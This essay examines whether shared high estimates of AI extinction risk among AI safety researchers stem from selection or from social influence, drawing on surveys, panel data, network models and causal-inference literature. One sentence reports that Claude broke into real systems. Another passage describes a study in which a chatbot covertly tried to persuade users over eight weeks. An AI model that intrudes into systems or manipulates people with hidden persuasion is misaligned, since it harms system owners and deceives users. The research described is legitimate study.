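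*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 attendees gave immediately before and after the event. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice.

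How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this result, since more of the talk was new to the newcomers. Prior familiarity had no significant relation to people's first estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise wasn't simply because they started with lower estimates. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people.

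The attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially those least familiar with the topic. An hour of mostly one speaker's arguments seems to have made beginners both more worried and more certain. That doesn't mean they were wrong, but a careful newcomer might have left with more questions.

There are several reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people whose views had changed might feel they had known little before. About half of the roughly 180 attendees aren't in the results, including 40 who answered the first survey but not the second, some of whom may have left early because they weren't convinced. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

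The event also allows a rough comparison of selection and influence. Before Soares spoke, the audience's average was 34 points above the 16.2% mean among AI authors in 2023, and the event raised it by another six points. Selection therefore seems to have mattered about five times as much as what the audience heard. The comparison favors selection, because the two surveys differed in wording, format and date. Nearly half of the attendees also said they already knew a great deal or were experts, so earlier arguments had probably raised some of their estimates.

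Randomized experiments on the general public avoid the problem of self-selected participants. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The large sample let Hoes and Gilardi detect effects far smaller than Field could. But people can become more concerned after reading a headline without coming anywhere near a p(doom) of 25%.

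A deliberative poll would better test what the public thinks after hearing both sides at length. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run one with Meta, but it dealt with how chatbots should behave. No one seems to have published a deliberative poll on extinction risk from AI.

### Could repeated exposure close the gap?

Changes in odds make it easier to compare people who start at 0.1% with people who start at 50%. The figures for Harvard are averages and the others are medians:

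| Group | Exposure | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, tournament | 4 months | 6% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 4 months | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.76 |
| Concerned group, collaboration | 8 weeks | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Sceptics, collaboration | 8 weeks | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Harvard audience | 1 hour | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |

The 25% median among the AI safety community's leaders corresponds to 6.3 times the odds of the 5% median among AI authors. None of these groups' odds rose by nearly that much. The tournament's experts and the concerned participants, who had the most contact with sceptics, became less worried.

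Repeated exposure could add up, however. If every event moved people as much as the one at Harvard, it would take about seven events to multiply their odds by 6.3, or about four for people who had heard only a little beforehand. Someone who joins an AI safety reading group could easily have that much exposure in a month. But the effect must shrink with repetition, and the Harvard results suggest that it shrinks fast, because people who already knew a great deal moved by only three points. A newcomer's estimate might therefore level off well short of 25%.

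Opinions on other subjects can move much further in one sitting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved people's views on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. A view on economic policy isn't a probability, so this doesn't translate into a change in p(doom), but it shows that brief persuasion doesn't always produce small shifts. The people in the AI experiments who moved least had usually thought hard about the question already, and many had defended their answers to others.

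The same researchers had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views whenever the policy came up over eight weeks, which moved opinions by only one point. So longer exposure doesn't guarantee more influence, and a few deliberate attempts to persuade a newcomer could matter more than years of passing remarks from colleagues. But a chatbot that hides its purpose is a poor substitute for colleagues who say openly what they think and whose respect the newcomer wants.

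None of these experiments changed participants' jobs, friends or reading habits. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on AI risk, the same time a new member of an AI safety team spends on it in two weeks. The experiments are strong evidence that brief exposure to the arguments doesn't convert informed sceptics, but weak evidence about how years in the field affect someone who starts out undecided.

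The format of a question can also outweigh any effect of arguments. Karger and colleagues found that examples of unlikely events drastically lowered the public's estimates. When they tried again without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. An experiment on arguments should therefore keep its questions identical throughout.

### The missing experiment

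No one seems to have published an experiment in which like-minded groups discussed AI risk. Field's experts read alone, the Harvard audience listened to a speaker, and the adversarial collaboration paired opponents. Group polarization, which critics of the AI safety community often cite as an explanation, has therefore not been tested directly on AI risk.

The closest thing to an enclave was the stage of the forecasting tournament in which experts worked only with other experts, though the teams mixed specialists in AI with specialists in other dangers. Karger's figures in the interview cover only the beginning and end of the tournament. If talking among themselves made the AI experts more worried, the later stages more than reversed the effect. The organisers collected forecasts at every stage, so comparing each person's forecasts before and after the experts-only stage would be an easy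 first test.

A better experiment would recruit people who have heard little about AI risk and find out which way they lean. Some would discuss the subject in like-minded groups while others read the same arguments alone, which would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of group discussion. If the people in groups became no more worried than the solitary readers, the arguments would account for any increase in worry. If they became much more worried than the solitary readers and stayed that way for months, outsiders would have good reason to discount some of the agreement among safety researchers.

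## Whether members' estimates change after they join

If selection alone explains why members of the AI safety community have similar estimates of AI risk, they already held roughly their present estimates when they joined. Group polarization and shared evidence both imply that members' estimates changed after they joined. The first step is therefore to find out whether individual members' estimates changed, and the community's average is a poor guide to that.

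### Splitting up a change in the average

Suppose researchers survey the whole community twice, a few years apart. Stayers answer both times, leavers only the first time and entrants only the second. The change in the average is then exactly

(S₂ − S₁) + e × (E − S₂) − l × (L − S₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the stayers' average estimates in the first and second surveys, E is the entrants' average in the second, and L is the leavers' average in the first. Entrants make up a share e of the second group, and leavers a share l of the first. The three terms are the contributions of changed minds, entry and exit. Here is an invented example:

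| | Share of first group | Share of second group | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 80% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Leavers | 20% | – | 10% | – |
| Entrants | – | 50% | – | 35% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 18% | 30% |

The group's average estimate rises by 12 points. Of this rise, 5 points come from stayers changing their minds. New members add another 5, because their average is 10 points above the stayers' and they make up half of the final group. The departure of some members adds the other 2, because their average was 10 points below the stayers' and they made up a fifth of the first group. Someone who saw only the two group averages might think that the typical member had raised their estimate by 12 points.

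The average estimate can also stay the same while members' estimates change. If every original member's estimate rises from 20% to 30%, nobody leaves, and an equal number of people join with estimates of 10%, the average stays at 20%.

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the changes, but it can lead us to attribute a change to the wrong cause. The entrants' 35% comes from the second survey, perhaps two years after they joined. If they arrived at 25% and rose to 35% as members, the 5 points attributed to entry actually came from members changing their minds. Newcomers' estimates probably change most easily, so surveys several years apart will tend to make selection look more important than it is.

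Drop-out can cause the opposite mistake, making it seem that the community influenced its members when it didn't. Suppose ten members start at 20%, and over a year five drift up to 30% and five drift down to 10%, for no particular reason. Their average is still 20%, but if the five who became less worried leave before the second survey, the average among those who remain will be 30%. Researchers can avoid this mistake only by also questioning people who have left.

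### Repeated surveys of the community

In *existential risk from ai survey results*, the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI questions, 44 of about 117 people replied. Their mean estimates on two questions were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), the write-up of the February poll, reports a mean of 34% and a median of 25%. At face value, the community's estimates barely changed during five years of very fast AI progress. That would be evidence against the idea that members keep pushing one another's estimates upwards, though less worried newcomers could also have offset a rise among longer-standing members.

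The two surveys are hard to compare, however. The 2021 survey covered futures that were far worse than they could have been, and one of its two questions was limited to cases caused by too little technical safety research. The 2026 poll covered only extinction or permanent disempowerment, but from any cause. Its respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it.

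A second 2021 survey of similar people shows how much such differences can matter. Its mean was 23% and its median only 10%, although one of its organisers thought its broader question should have produced higher answers than the first survey's. Its median was 10 to 20 points below the first survey's two medians, while the 2026 median falls between those two.

Differences in who responds can also change a survey's average. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, a companion post to the first 2021 survey, gives separate results for the 27 people who named their employer. On the question about too little safety research, the five from MIRI averaged 70% and the other 22 averaged about 19%. Including the MIRI respondents raised the overall average by about nine points, to 28%. If those five had not responded, a comparison with a later survey that included them could have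 shown a large rise in worry even if nobody had changed their mind.

Repeated surveys of outsiders could at least show how much the news was changing everyone's estimates. AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical since 2016. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more. A similar but not identical question in another survey got a median of 2%, so the effect of different wording can easily be mistaken for a change in people's estimates.

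Individual researchers may have changed their views even though the figure stayed at 5%. AI Impacts surveys people who recently published at certain conferences, so the group it surveys changes over time, and in 2023 it expanded from two conferences to six. People who say 5% only because they can't rule the outcome out might also keep giving that answer after becoming somewhat more worried.

### Newcomers and veterans

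Researchers with only one survey sometimes compare new members with long-standing ones, who should give higher estimates if time in a field makes people more worried about AI. AI researchers in general don't seem to follow this pattern. A commenter on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* (Grace, 2023) found no clear correlation in the 2022 data between p(doom) and time spent in a research area. But most respondents worked in fields where hardly anyone discusses extinction, so this is little evidence of how years in AI safety would affect estimates.

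The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had more relevant experience, but familiarity with the subject made no clear difference to their estimates before the talk. Selection could easily produce this result even if exposure does have a lasting effect. People who know almost nothing about the subject but still attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most beginners.

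Veterans may also have been different from the start. In the 2015 annual survey of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety or donate to it, newcomers to the movement were less keen on fighting global poverty than veterans were. By the 2017 survey, newcomers were keener than veterans. Part of that later difference may be that the movement had begun to attract different people, so a single survey like the 2017 one can't show that members lose interest in poverty over time.

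### Following the same people

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, avoided this problem by matching the responses of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Between the surveys, 36 of them came to see AI as a top or near-top priority, and only 7 stopped seeing it that way. Nine moved towards prioritizing global poverty, and 17 moved away from it. This is the best published evidence that people in or near the AI safety community change their minds after joining, which selection alone can't explain.

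The evidence is about priorities, though, and someone can give AI a higher priority without changing their p(doom), for instance after deciding that other people are neglecting the problem. Effective altruists who lost interest in the movement were also unlikely to fill in a second survey, and they may have included people who found its growing focus on AI silly. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, so people outside the movement might have shifted in the same direction.

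Other surveys ask people whether they have changed their views. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of 1,944 people said they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they got involved. Most of those who switched had favoured global poverty, and most moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and improving the long-term future. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched. Deeper involvement may have changed their minds, but people who adopt the causes a movement's leaders favour may also find it easier to become deeply involved.

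Answers like these depend on memory. A consultant who worked on a bank's internet strategy in 1998 recalls that almost all the senior managers dismissed the internet as irrelevant to real businesses. A year later they complained that he had misrepresented them, and said they had clearly believed it would be central to banking. If safety researchers misremember in the same way, they will say that they were always worried, and surveys that rely on memory will exaggerate the role of selection. People who enjoy telling a conversion story may instead exaggerate how much their views changed.

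*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a newer panel with a wider range of experts. In the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. About 15% of the 264 raised their ratings by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

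For every four people who raised their estimate a lot, about three lowered it a lot. If a community's less impressed members tend to leave, ordinary changes of this size in both directions could make estimates rise steadily among those who remain. But expecting AI to have a large impact is different from expecting a catastrophe, and most of the same experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

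In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. There is no earlier round to compare these estimates with. But the survey closed seven weeks before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems, so asking the same people again would show how much the events of the summer changed their estimates.

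### Courses and fellowships

Introductory courses and fellowships are the natural place to study people before they become members. One student on an AI safety course run by BlueDot kept a public diary. After the group discussed what would happen if someone suddenly released a human-level AI agent, the student was struck by how inevitable escalation seemed, and recorded that their p(doom) had risen from 10% to 50%.

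This student had already left a job in the hope of finding AI safety work. At 10%, they started with about twice the odds of the median AI author, which is the kind of gap selection would produce. The course then multiplied their odds by nine, so in this one case what happened after joining mattered far more than selection. But the case may not be typical, because students whose estimates don't change have less reason to write about it.

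Fellowship organisers have seen more people, and disagree about how much they change. An organiser of a summer fellowship on existential risk in Chicago reported that fellows who arrived knowing little about such risks became dramatically more aware of them. The organiser of a similar programme in Cambridge replied that surveys of several fellowships showed something rather different. He or she suggested that Cambridge, which had more than 650 applicants for about 24 places, may have picked people who were already engaged with the subject. A programme that selects such people has little room to change their views, so its before-and-after survey will make it look as if selection explains the field's similar beliefs.

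The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety hackathons, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after two of the events and offered to share the results privately. These results may be useful, but as with the Harvard survey, drop-out and a wish to please the organisers could distort them. Asking the same questions of applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide better evidence, since they began with much the same interests and read the same news.

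### Public records of one person's estimates

A few people have published their estimate more than once, so comparing their estimates doesn't depend on their memory. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* is the sequel to a post from just over a year earlier that gave 3.38%. The writer published the first number after a live debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. The writer's estimate was evidently still low after the debate, and most of the change came later.

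Going from 3.38% to 17.42% multiplies the odds by six, almost the same factor that separates the median AI author from the median leader in the February poll. So individuals' estimates do sometimes change that much in a year. Published accounts don't show how often this happens, because people whose estimates stay the same have little reason to write about it, and people who write about AI risk at all are a small, interested minority.

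Other accounts give the direction of a change but no numbers. One superforecaster wrote that their views on AI risk had recently moved towards those common on LessWrong, though they remained far from 50%. The person at 80,000 Hours whose estimate is near 5% described a habit of deferring "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and are very worried. Someone with this habit will become more worried whenever those people do, even without hearing a new argument. The same person noted that the habit gives people in the Bay Area a reason to state more extreme numbers, so that those who discount them end up closer to the estimate that people in the Bay Area think is right.

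### Moving to the Bay Area

The best-known testimony about influence is Sempere's claim that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see more risk from AI. Sempere thinks that leading figures there treat arguments for high risk as the rational ones, which rewards newcomers for accepting them. Taking people out of their normal surroundings also makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, true or false.

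In support, Sempere quotes a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking. The cofounder, who has since left, said the workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared of AI risk in a particular way, and possibly of recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. If this account is accurate, at least some of the influence was deliberate. But the account covers one organisation some years ago, and Sempere doesn't expect it to generalise.

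The claim that people become more worried about AI after moving to the Bay Area is plausible, but it is an impression with no figures behind it. People who move there to work on AI safety have usually been growing more worried already, which is why they move. Many of them take jobs that let them see unreleased models, which could also affect their estimates. Friends are more likely to notice someone who comes back from Berkeley expecting a catastrophe than someone whose views haven't changed. The commenter who went through the 2022 survey data did find that North American researchers were more likely than researchers elsewhere to give a high p(doom), but that finding doesn't separate the Bay Area from the rest of North America.

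American work visas offer a way to test whether living in the Bay Area changes people's estimates of AI risk. Luck partly decides which foreign applicants get a visa, so people with Bay Area job offers who were refused one are a good comparison group for those who moved. If both groups became equally worried over the next two years, living there made little difference.

### Members who became less worried

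Sempere, for example, moved the other way. In the post on high risk estimates, Sempere argues largely against a view of AI absorbed between 2016 and 2019 from people around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. By the time of writing, Sempere put the probability of doom by 2070 at around 10% and had discounted the community's claims, partly because some of its members worked so hard to persuade people.

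Interest in AI grew strongly in Hurford and Barnett's panel, but 13 people still moved AI out of first place on their lists, while 24 moved it into first place.

The AI experts in the forecasting tournament and the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration also became less worried overall, but they were in regular contact with sceptics, which is the opposite of what critics say happens in the AI safety community. Those studies are good evidence that high estimates can fall, but not of how estimates change when everyone in an office shares them.

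### Why a rise doesn't prove group polarization

If a good panel study found that members become more worried after joining, one explanation would be that the news about AI had changed. In April 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of task that AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

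News like this can raise a person's p(doom) even if her view of AI's dangers hasn't changed. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and she agrees with the median expert that the risk is 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 4%. If the news leads her to raise that chance to 75%, her overall estimate doubles to 8%.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so those who think doom is unlikely should expect to worry less over time. If they grow steadily more worried instead, something may be wrong with how they form their beliefs. Carlsmith allows an exception for people who think the risk is small but depends on an earlier event that is likely to happen.

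For example, someone might think there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 7%. There is then a 70% chance that her estimate will rise to 10% before it can fall, and a 30% chance that it will drop to zero because AGI doesn't come. A community of such people would probably become more worried together for years, and reasonably so. But this exception only explains a rise from 7% to 10%. If her estimate is 40% by the time AGI arrives, she must also have changed her mind about how dangerous AGI is.

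An estimate that rises after someone joins may also have been rising beforehand. For example, someone's estimate might go from 5% to 10% to 20% to 30% over four years as she reads more, and she might take a job in AI safety in the third year. A survey that starts on her first day will record only the rise from 20% to 30%, and researchers may attribute it to her colleagues, although her estimate was already rising. Two or three estimates from before she joined would reveal the trend, but hardly anyone has them.

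People may also join when they are unusually worried, perhaps just after reading a frightening book or seeing a week of bad news. Left alone, many of them would calm down and lower their estimates. If colleagues keep those estimates from falling, they are influencing the new members even though a survey finds no change.

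## When selection and influence operate together

Many people read AI safety forums for years before they apply for a job in the field. If the forums raise someone's p(doom) from 5% to 25% and she then joins a safety team, a survey of new staff will show that she was already worried when she joined. This looks like selection, even though the forums influenced her beliefs. It is just as easy to mistake selection for influence, because the community looks more persuasive than it is if the members it fails to persuade drop out.

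Selection and influence also occur together in other settings. In *Empirical Models of Social Learning in a Large, Evolving Network*, Bener, Çağlayan and colleagues (2016) followed a large network of mobile device users for a month. They found at least some support for three processes at once: people formed ties with similar people, dropped ties with dissimilar ones, and became more like those they stayed in touch with.

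### How each cause feeds the other

Selection and influence can strengthen each other. Worried people are more likely to join, so the community leans towards worry. Members then mostly bring up arguments for worry, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts, and newcomers mostly hear high estimates of the risk. These discussions raise the typical estimate, which makes the community more comfortable for someone who puts the risk at 40%. Someone who puts it at 1% finds the community stranger and is less likely to apply or stay, so the next newcomers are more worried than the last.

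The total rise produced by the loop depends on how large each rise is compared with the one before. Suppose the first round raises the community's average by 10 points, and each rise causes another half as large. The later rises are 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, and the total approaches 20. If each rise is 80% as large as the one before, the total approaches 50. In general, if each rise is a fraction f of the one before, the total approaches the first rise multiplied by 1/(1 − f), as long as f is below 1. Otherwise the rises never shrink, and something else has to stop them, such as a shortage of very worried people to recruit.

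The 2021 and 2026 surveys of the community are hard to compare, but they show no sign of a loop that strong. The loop can also run in reverse. If AI safety becomes fashionable and attracts people who are less worried, the community's lean towards worry weakens, newcomers hear more reassuring arguments, and sceptics find it easier to stay.

A loop like this makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly, even with perfect data. Suppose that discussion doubles the odds people give to catastrophe if their group leans towards worry, but changes nothing in a typical group, where the arguments balance. The group's average p(doom) would then be:

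| | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people | 6% | 6% |
| People who chose AI safety | 20% | 33% |

The gap to explain is 27 points, from 6% to 33%. There would be no gap without selection, and it would be 14 points without discussion. Selection is therefore responsible for all 27 points and discussion for 13. These add up to 40 because 13 of the points need both causes and are counted twice. The formula for splitting up a change in the average would assign 14 points to entry and 13 to changed minds, but only because it divides the total according to when each change happened.

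We can still ask how much the gap would shrink if one of the causes were removed. That question has an answer, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to change how the community recruits or argues.

### Rewiring ties or copying opinions

Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, built perhaps the simplest model that combines the two causes. It starts with a network of people whose ties and opinions are random. Each step goes as follows:

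1. Pick a person at random. If she has no ties, do nothing.
2. With probability φ, take one of her ties at random and move its other end to someone who shares her opinion.
3. Otherwise, she copies the opinion of a random neighbour.

The steps repeat until every tie connects people who agree. The parameter φ sets the mix, from pure influence at 0 to pure selection at 1.

Under pure selection, people keep their opinions and form ties with others who share them. If there are ten people per opinion, the final groups have about ten members each. Under pure influence, ties stay fixed and people change their opinions until everyone who is connected, directly or through others, agrees. If people have four ties on average, about 98% of them belong to one connected part of the network, so nearly everyone ends up with the same opinion.

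The change between these outcomes is fairly abrupt. With the same settings, one giant like-minded group forms when φ is below about 0.46, and only small groups form above that. Near that point, two communities with almost the same habits could end up very different.

Selection also works much faster than influence in this model. When the population grows from a thousand to a million, the number of steps per person needed to reach agreement roughly doubles under pure selection but grows about a thousandfold under pure influence.

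In the model, friends end up agreeing whether selection or influence dominates. The final group sizes would help distinguish the two only if we knew how many people held each opinion at the start, and nobody has that figure for AI risk. The model also can't explain high risk estimates, because its opinions are labels, like religions, and copying spreads existing labels without creating more extreme ones.

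### Swapping arguments with similar people

Opinions can become more extreme if people exchange arguments instead of copying conclusions. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) present the full version of the model, which has 60 arguments. They show that it produces extreme camps only when selection and influence are both present.

If people move towards the average opinion of those they meet, everyone ends up agreeing. If they do this only with people who already hold similar opinions, several moderate clusters form but don't move further apart. The clusters eventually merge if people have even a 1% chance of responding to someone outside their own. If people swap arguments but don't care whom they talk to, everyone again ends up agreeing.

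In simulations, the population split into two extreme camps only when people both swapped arguments and strongly preferred similar partners. In one simulation, 100 people each began with five arguments for a position and five against, so everyone started out neutral. After 30,000 conversations, almost everyone was at one extreme or the other.

In the model, groups rarely split completely unless people very strongly prefer similar partners. The chance of choosing a partner is proportional to their similarity raised to a power. At a power of 3, someone half as similar is only an eighth as likely to be chosen, yet just one simulation in 500 ended in a complete split. At lower powers none did. When one person learns counterarguments from an opponent, they spread to that person's friends, so a few conversations between opponents can moderate a whole camp's views. If AI safety works like this,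 members who regularly talk to sceptics also protect colleagues who never do from polarization.

Mäs and Flache also tested the idea on 96 participants in groups of eight, who discussed where to build a leisure centre between two towns. Each participant began with three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. They talked by computer to the three others who leaned the same way, then to the four who leaned the other way.

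When participants saw only each other's opinions, conversations between like-minded people had no clear effect. When they exchanged arguments, an index of division within the group rose by about 1.7 points per like-minded conversation. It then fell by about 2.75 points per conversation with the other side, which more than reversed the increase.

The experiment shows that the process can happen but not that it is common. The results exclude six of the 18 groups because the starting arguments hadn't given people the intended leanings. The experimenters also made sure that like-minded partners had no new counterarguments to offer each other, whereas real colleagues often do.

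People in this model never move away from their opponents' views, which appears to be realistic. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016) reports two experiments in which participants didn't move away from the opinions of people they disagreed with, even people they disliked. The further apart two participants' opinions were, the more they moved towards each other's views. This is some evidence against the idea that quarrels with accelerationists push safety researchers to higher estimates of risk.

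### The reflection problem

Checking whether people's estimates follow their group's average is not a reliable way to measure influence in a real community, because the average consists of those same people's estimates. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem and analysed it in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991).

Suppose each person's estimate is what her own reasons support, plus a fraction β of her group's average. The group's average is then the average that members' own reasons support, divided by (1 − β). Three very different safety teams could therefore all average 30%:

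| β | Average from members' own reasons | Team's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 30% |

In the first team there is no influence. In the last, members' own reasons would leave their estimates close to the typical AI author's, and influence accounts for the rest of the gap. Differences between members don't show how much influence there was either, because influence shifts everyone in a team by the same amount. A member whose own reasons put her five points above her colleagues is five points above them in all three teams.

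Researchers also have to know which group people are responding to. A safety researcher might follow her team, her favourite forum or her friends in Berkeley. Manski proved that someone who doesn't already know the group can't infer it from data on behaviour, or even tell whether influence exists. In his example, a researcher records students' ability, ethnicity and grades. The data would fit the theory that students match the grades of classmates with the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability has no direct effect. They would fit equally well if ability affected grades directly and classmates had no influence.

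Using last year's average instead of this year's solves the problem only if influence takes about a year. Manski concluded that behaviour alone is too weak as evidence, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own explanations of their actions. These explanations can be sincere but wrong, as they were in Sherif's experiment.

### How a hidden trait imitates influence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that data on who knows whom don't solve the problem of separating influence from selection, even though they let us check whether a person's estimate follows those of her particular friends. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people. The paper starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy might say yes because he copies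 his friend. But the two might also have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills would make either of them jump alone.

In AI safety, the hidden trait might be a willingness to take strange arguments seriously. Suppose half of people have it, and in any given year 60% of those with the trait and 10% of those without it are worried about AI. Suppose also that people work only with colleagues who match them on this trait, and that colleagues never discuss AI.

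If Ann's colleague Bea was worried last year, Bea probably has the trait, so Ann probably has it too and is more likely to be worried this year. The chance that Ann is worried is 53% if Bea was worried and 25% if she wasn't. Worry appears to spread from Bea to Ann, even though neither has talked about it.

In this example, the problem gets worse if we look only at people who weren't worried last year and see which of them became worried, though that is the obvious remedy. Ann's chance of becoming worried is now 46% if Bea was worried and 18% if she wasn't, a larger ratio than before. This happens because Ann's own answer last year is only a rough sign of whether she has the trait, and Bea's answer still adds information about it.

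Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people know and what they come to think, no method can separate influence from selection using observations alone, unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the two work.

They also tested a popular argument for influence based on one-sided ties. If junior researchers' views follow those of the people they admire, but not the other way round, influence seems the natural explanation. Yet in 5,000 simulations of a network without influence, this asymmetry appeared about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It arose because people tended to name friends who were closer to the middle on the hidden trait. Admired AI safety researchers surely differ from their admirers in many ways, so the same pattern among them would be weak evidence of influence.

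Influence can also produce a pattern that looks like selection. In another simulation, people of two types mostly knew others of their own type. Each person started with an opinion chosen by a coin toss, then copied their neighbours. One type came to hold mostly one opinion, even though type had no direct effect on opinion. If philosophers in AI safety turned out to be more worried than engineers, philosophical training might be the reason, but philosophers might also have picked up the worry from each other.

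### How large the error can be

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured the size of this mistake by tracking which of 27.4 million Yahoo instant messenger users started using a new mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in its first months.

In an early two-week comparison, people with at least one friend who used the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users. Aral and colleagues then compared them with people who were similar on 46 characteristics, such as age, location and the kinds of pages they read. The ratio fell to about three. For people with four or more friends who used the service, the comparison with randomly chosen users gave an estimate seven times as large as the comparison with similar people.

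The paper's summary says influence was overestimated by 300–700%, but estimates three to seven times as large are 200–600% too high. Similarity explained just over half of the adoptions that influence had seemed to cause. The remaining adoptions set an upper limit on influence, because the matched users may still have differed in unmeasured ways.

The overestimate of influence was largest among early adopters, who were also unusually similar to each other. The first people to worry about AI were probably unusually similar too, so accounts of how the idea spread among them may overstate influence more than accounts of its later spread.

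*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) compares such estimates with the results of an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some of the links that people's friends had shared. Seeing a friend share a link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it themselves. Without the experiment, a simple comparison would have given a figure of 28.5.

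Adjusting for age and gender barely improved the estimate. Adjusting as well for how often people had previously shared links from the same website brought it down to 8.9. So influence was real and large, but without an experiment, researchers could get close to its true size only if they knew how people had behaved before in very similar situations. Eckles and Bakshy warn that this is harder for new or rare behaviour. Their warning applies to many newcomers to AI safety, who have never estimated the risk before.

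People can share a link in a second and adopt an app in a few minutes, but they may form a view of AI risk over years. The exact ratios therefore won't apply to AI risk beliefs, but the error will probably be in the same direction, because people choose their colleagues and friends in AI safety at least as carefully as their contacts on a messenger.

When nobody has measured the hidden trait, researchers can still ask how strong it would have to be to explain the result. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) does this for the 2008 US bank bailout. The House of Representatives rejected the bill, then passed an amended version four days later after 58 members had switched from no to yes. Connected members seemed to influence each other's votes. That conclusion holds if their hidden similarity was mild, but not if it was moderate or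 strong.

In the example of Ann and Bea, a hidden trait alone made people with worried colleagues about twice as likely to be worried. If researchers found the same ratio among real colleagues in AI safety, they would have to explain why a hidden trait of that strength could not have produced it before attributing it to influence.

### What can separate them

Random assignment is the best way to separate influence from selection, and economists have used it to study roommates at Dartmouth. A fellowship could randomly assign fellows to groups that discuss AI risk. On average, the groups would then start out alike in every trait, measured or not. If fellows placed with more worried people became more worried, their groups almost certainly influenced them. The experiment wouldn't show whether the worried fellows had passed on good evidence or only their mood.

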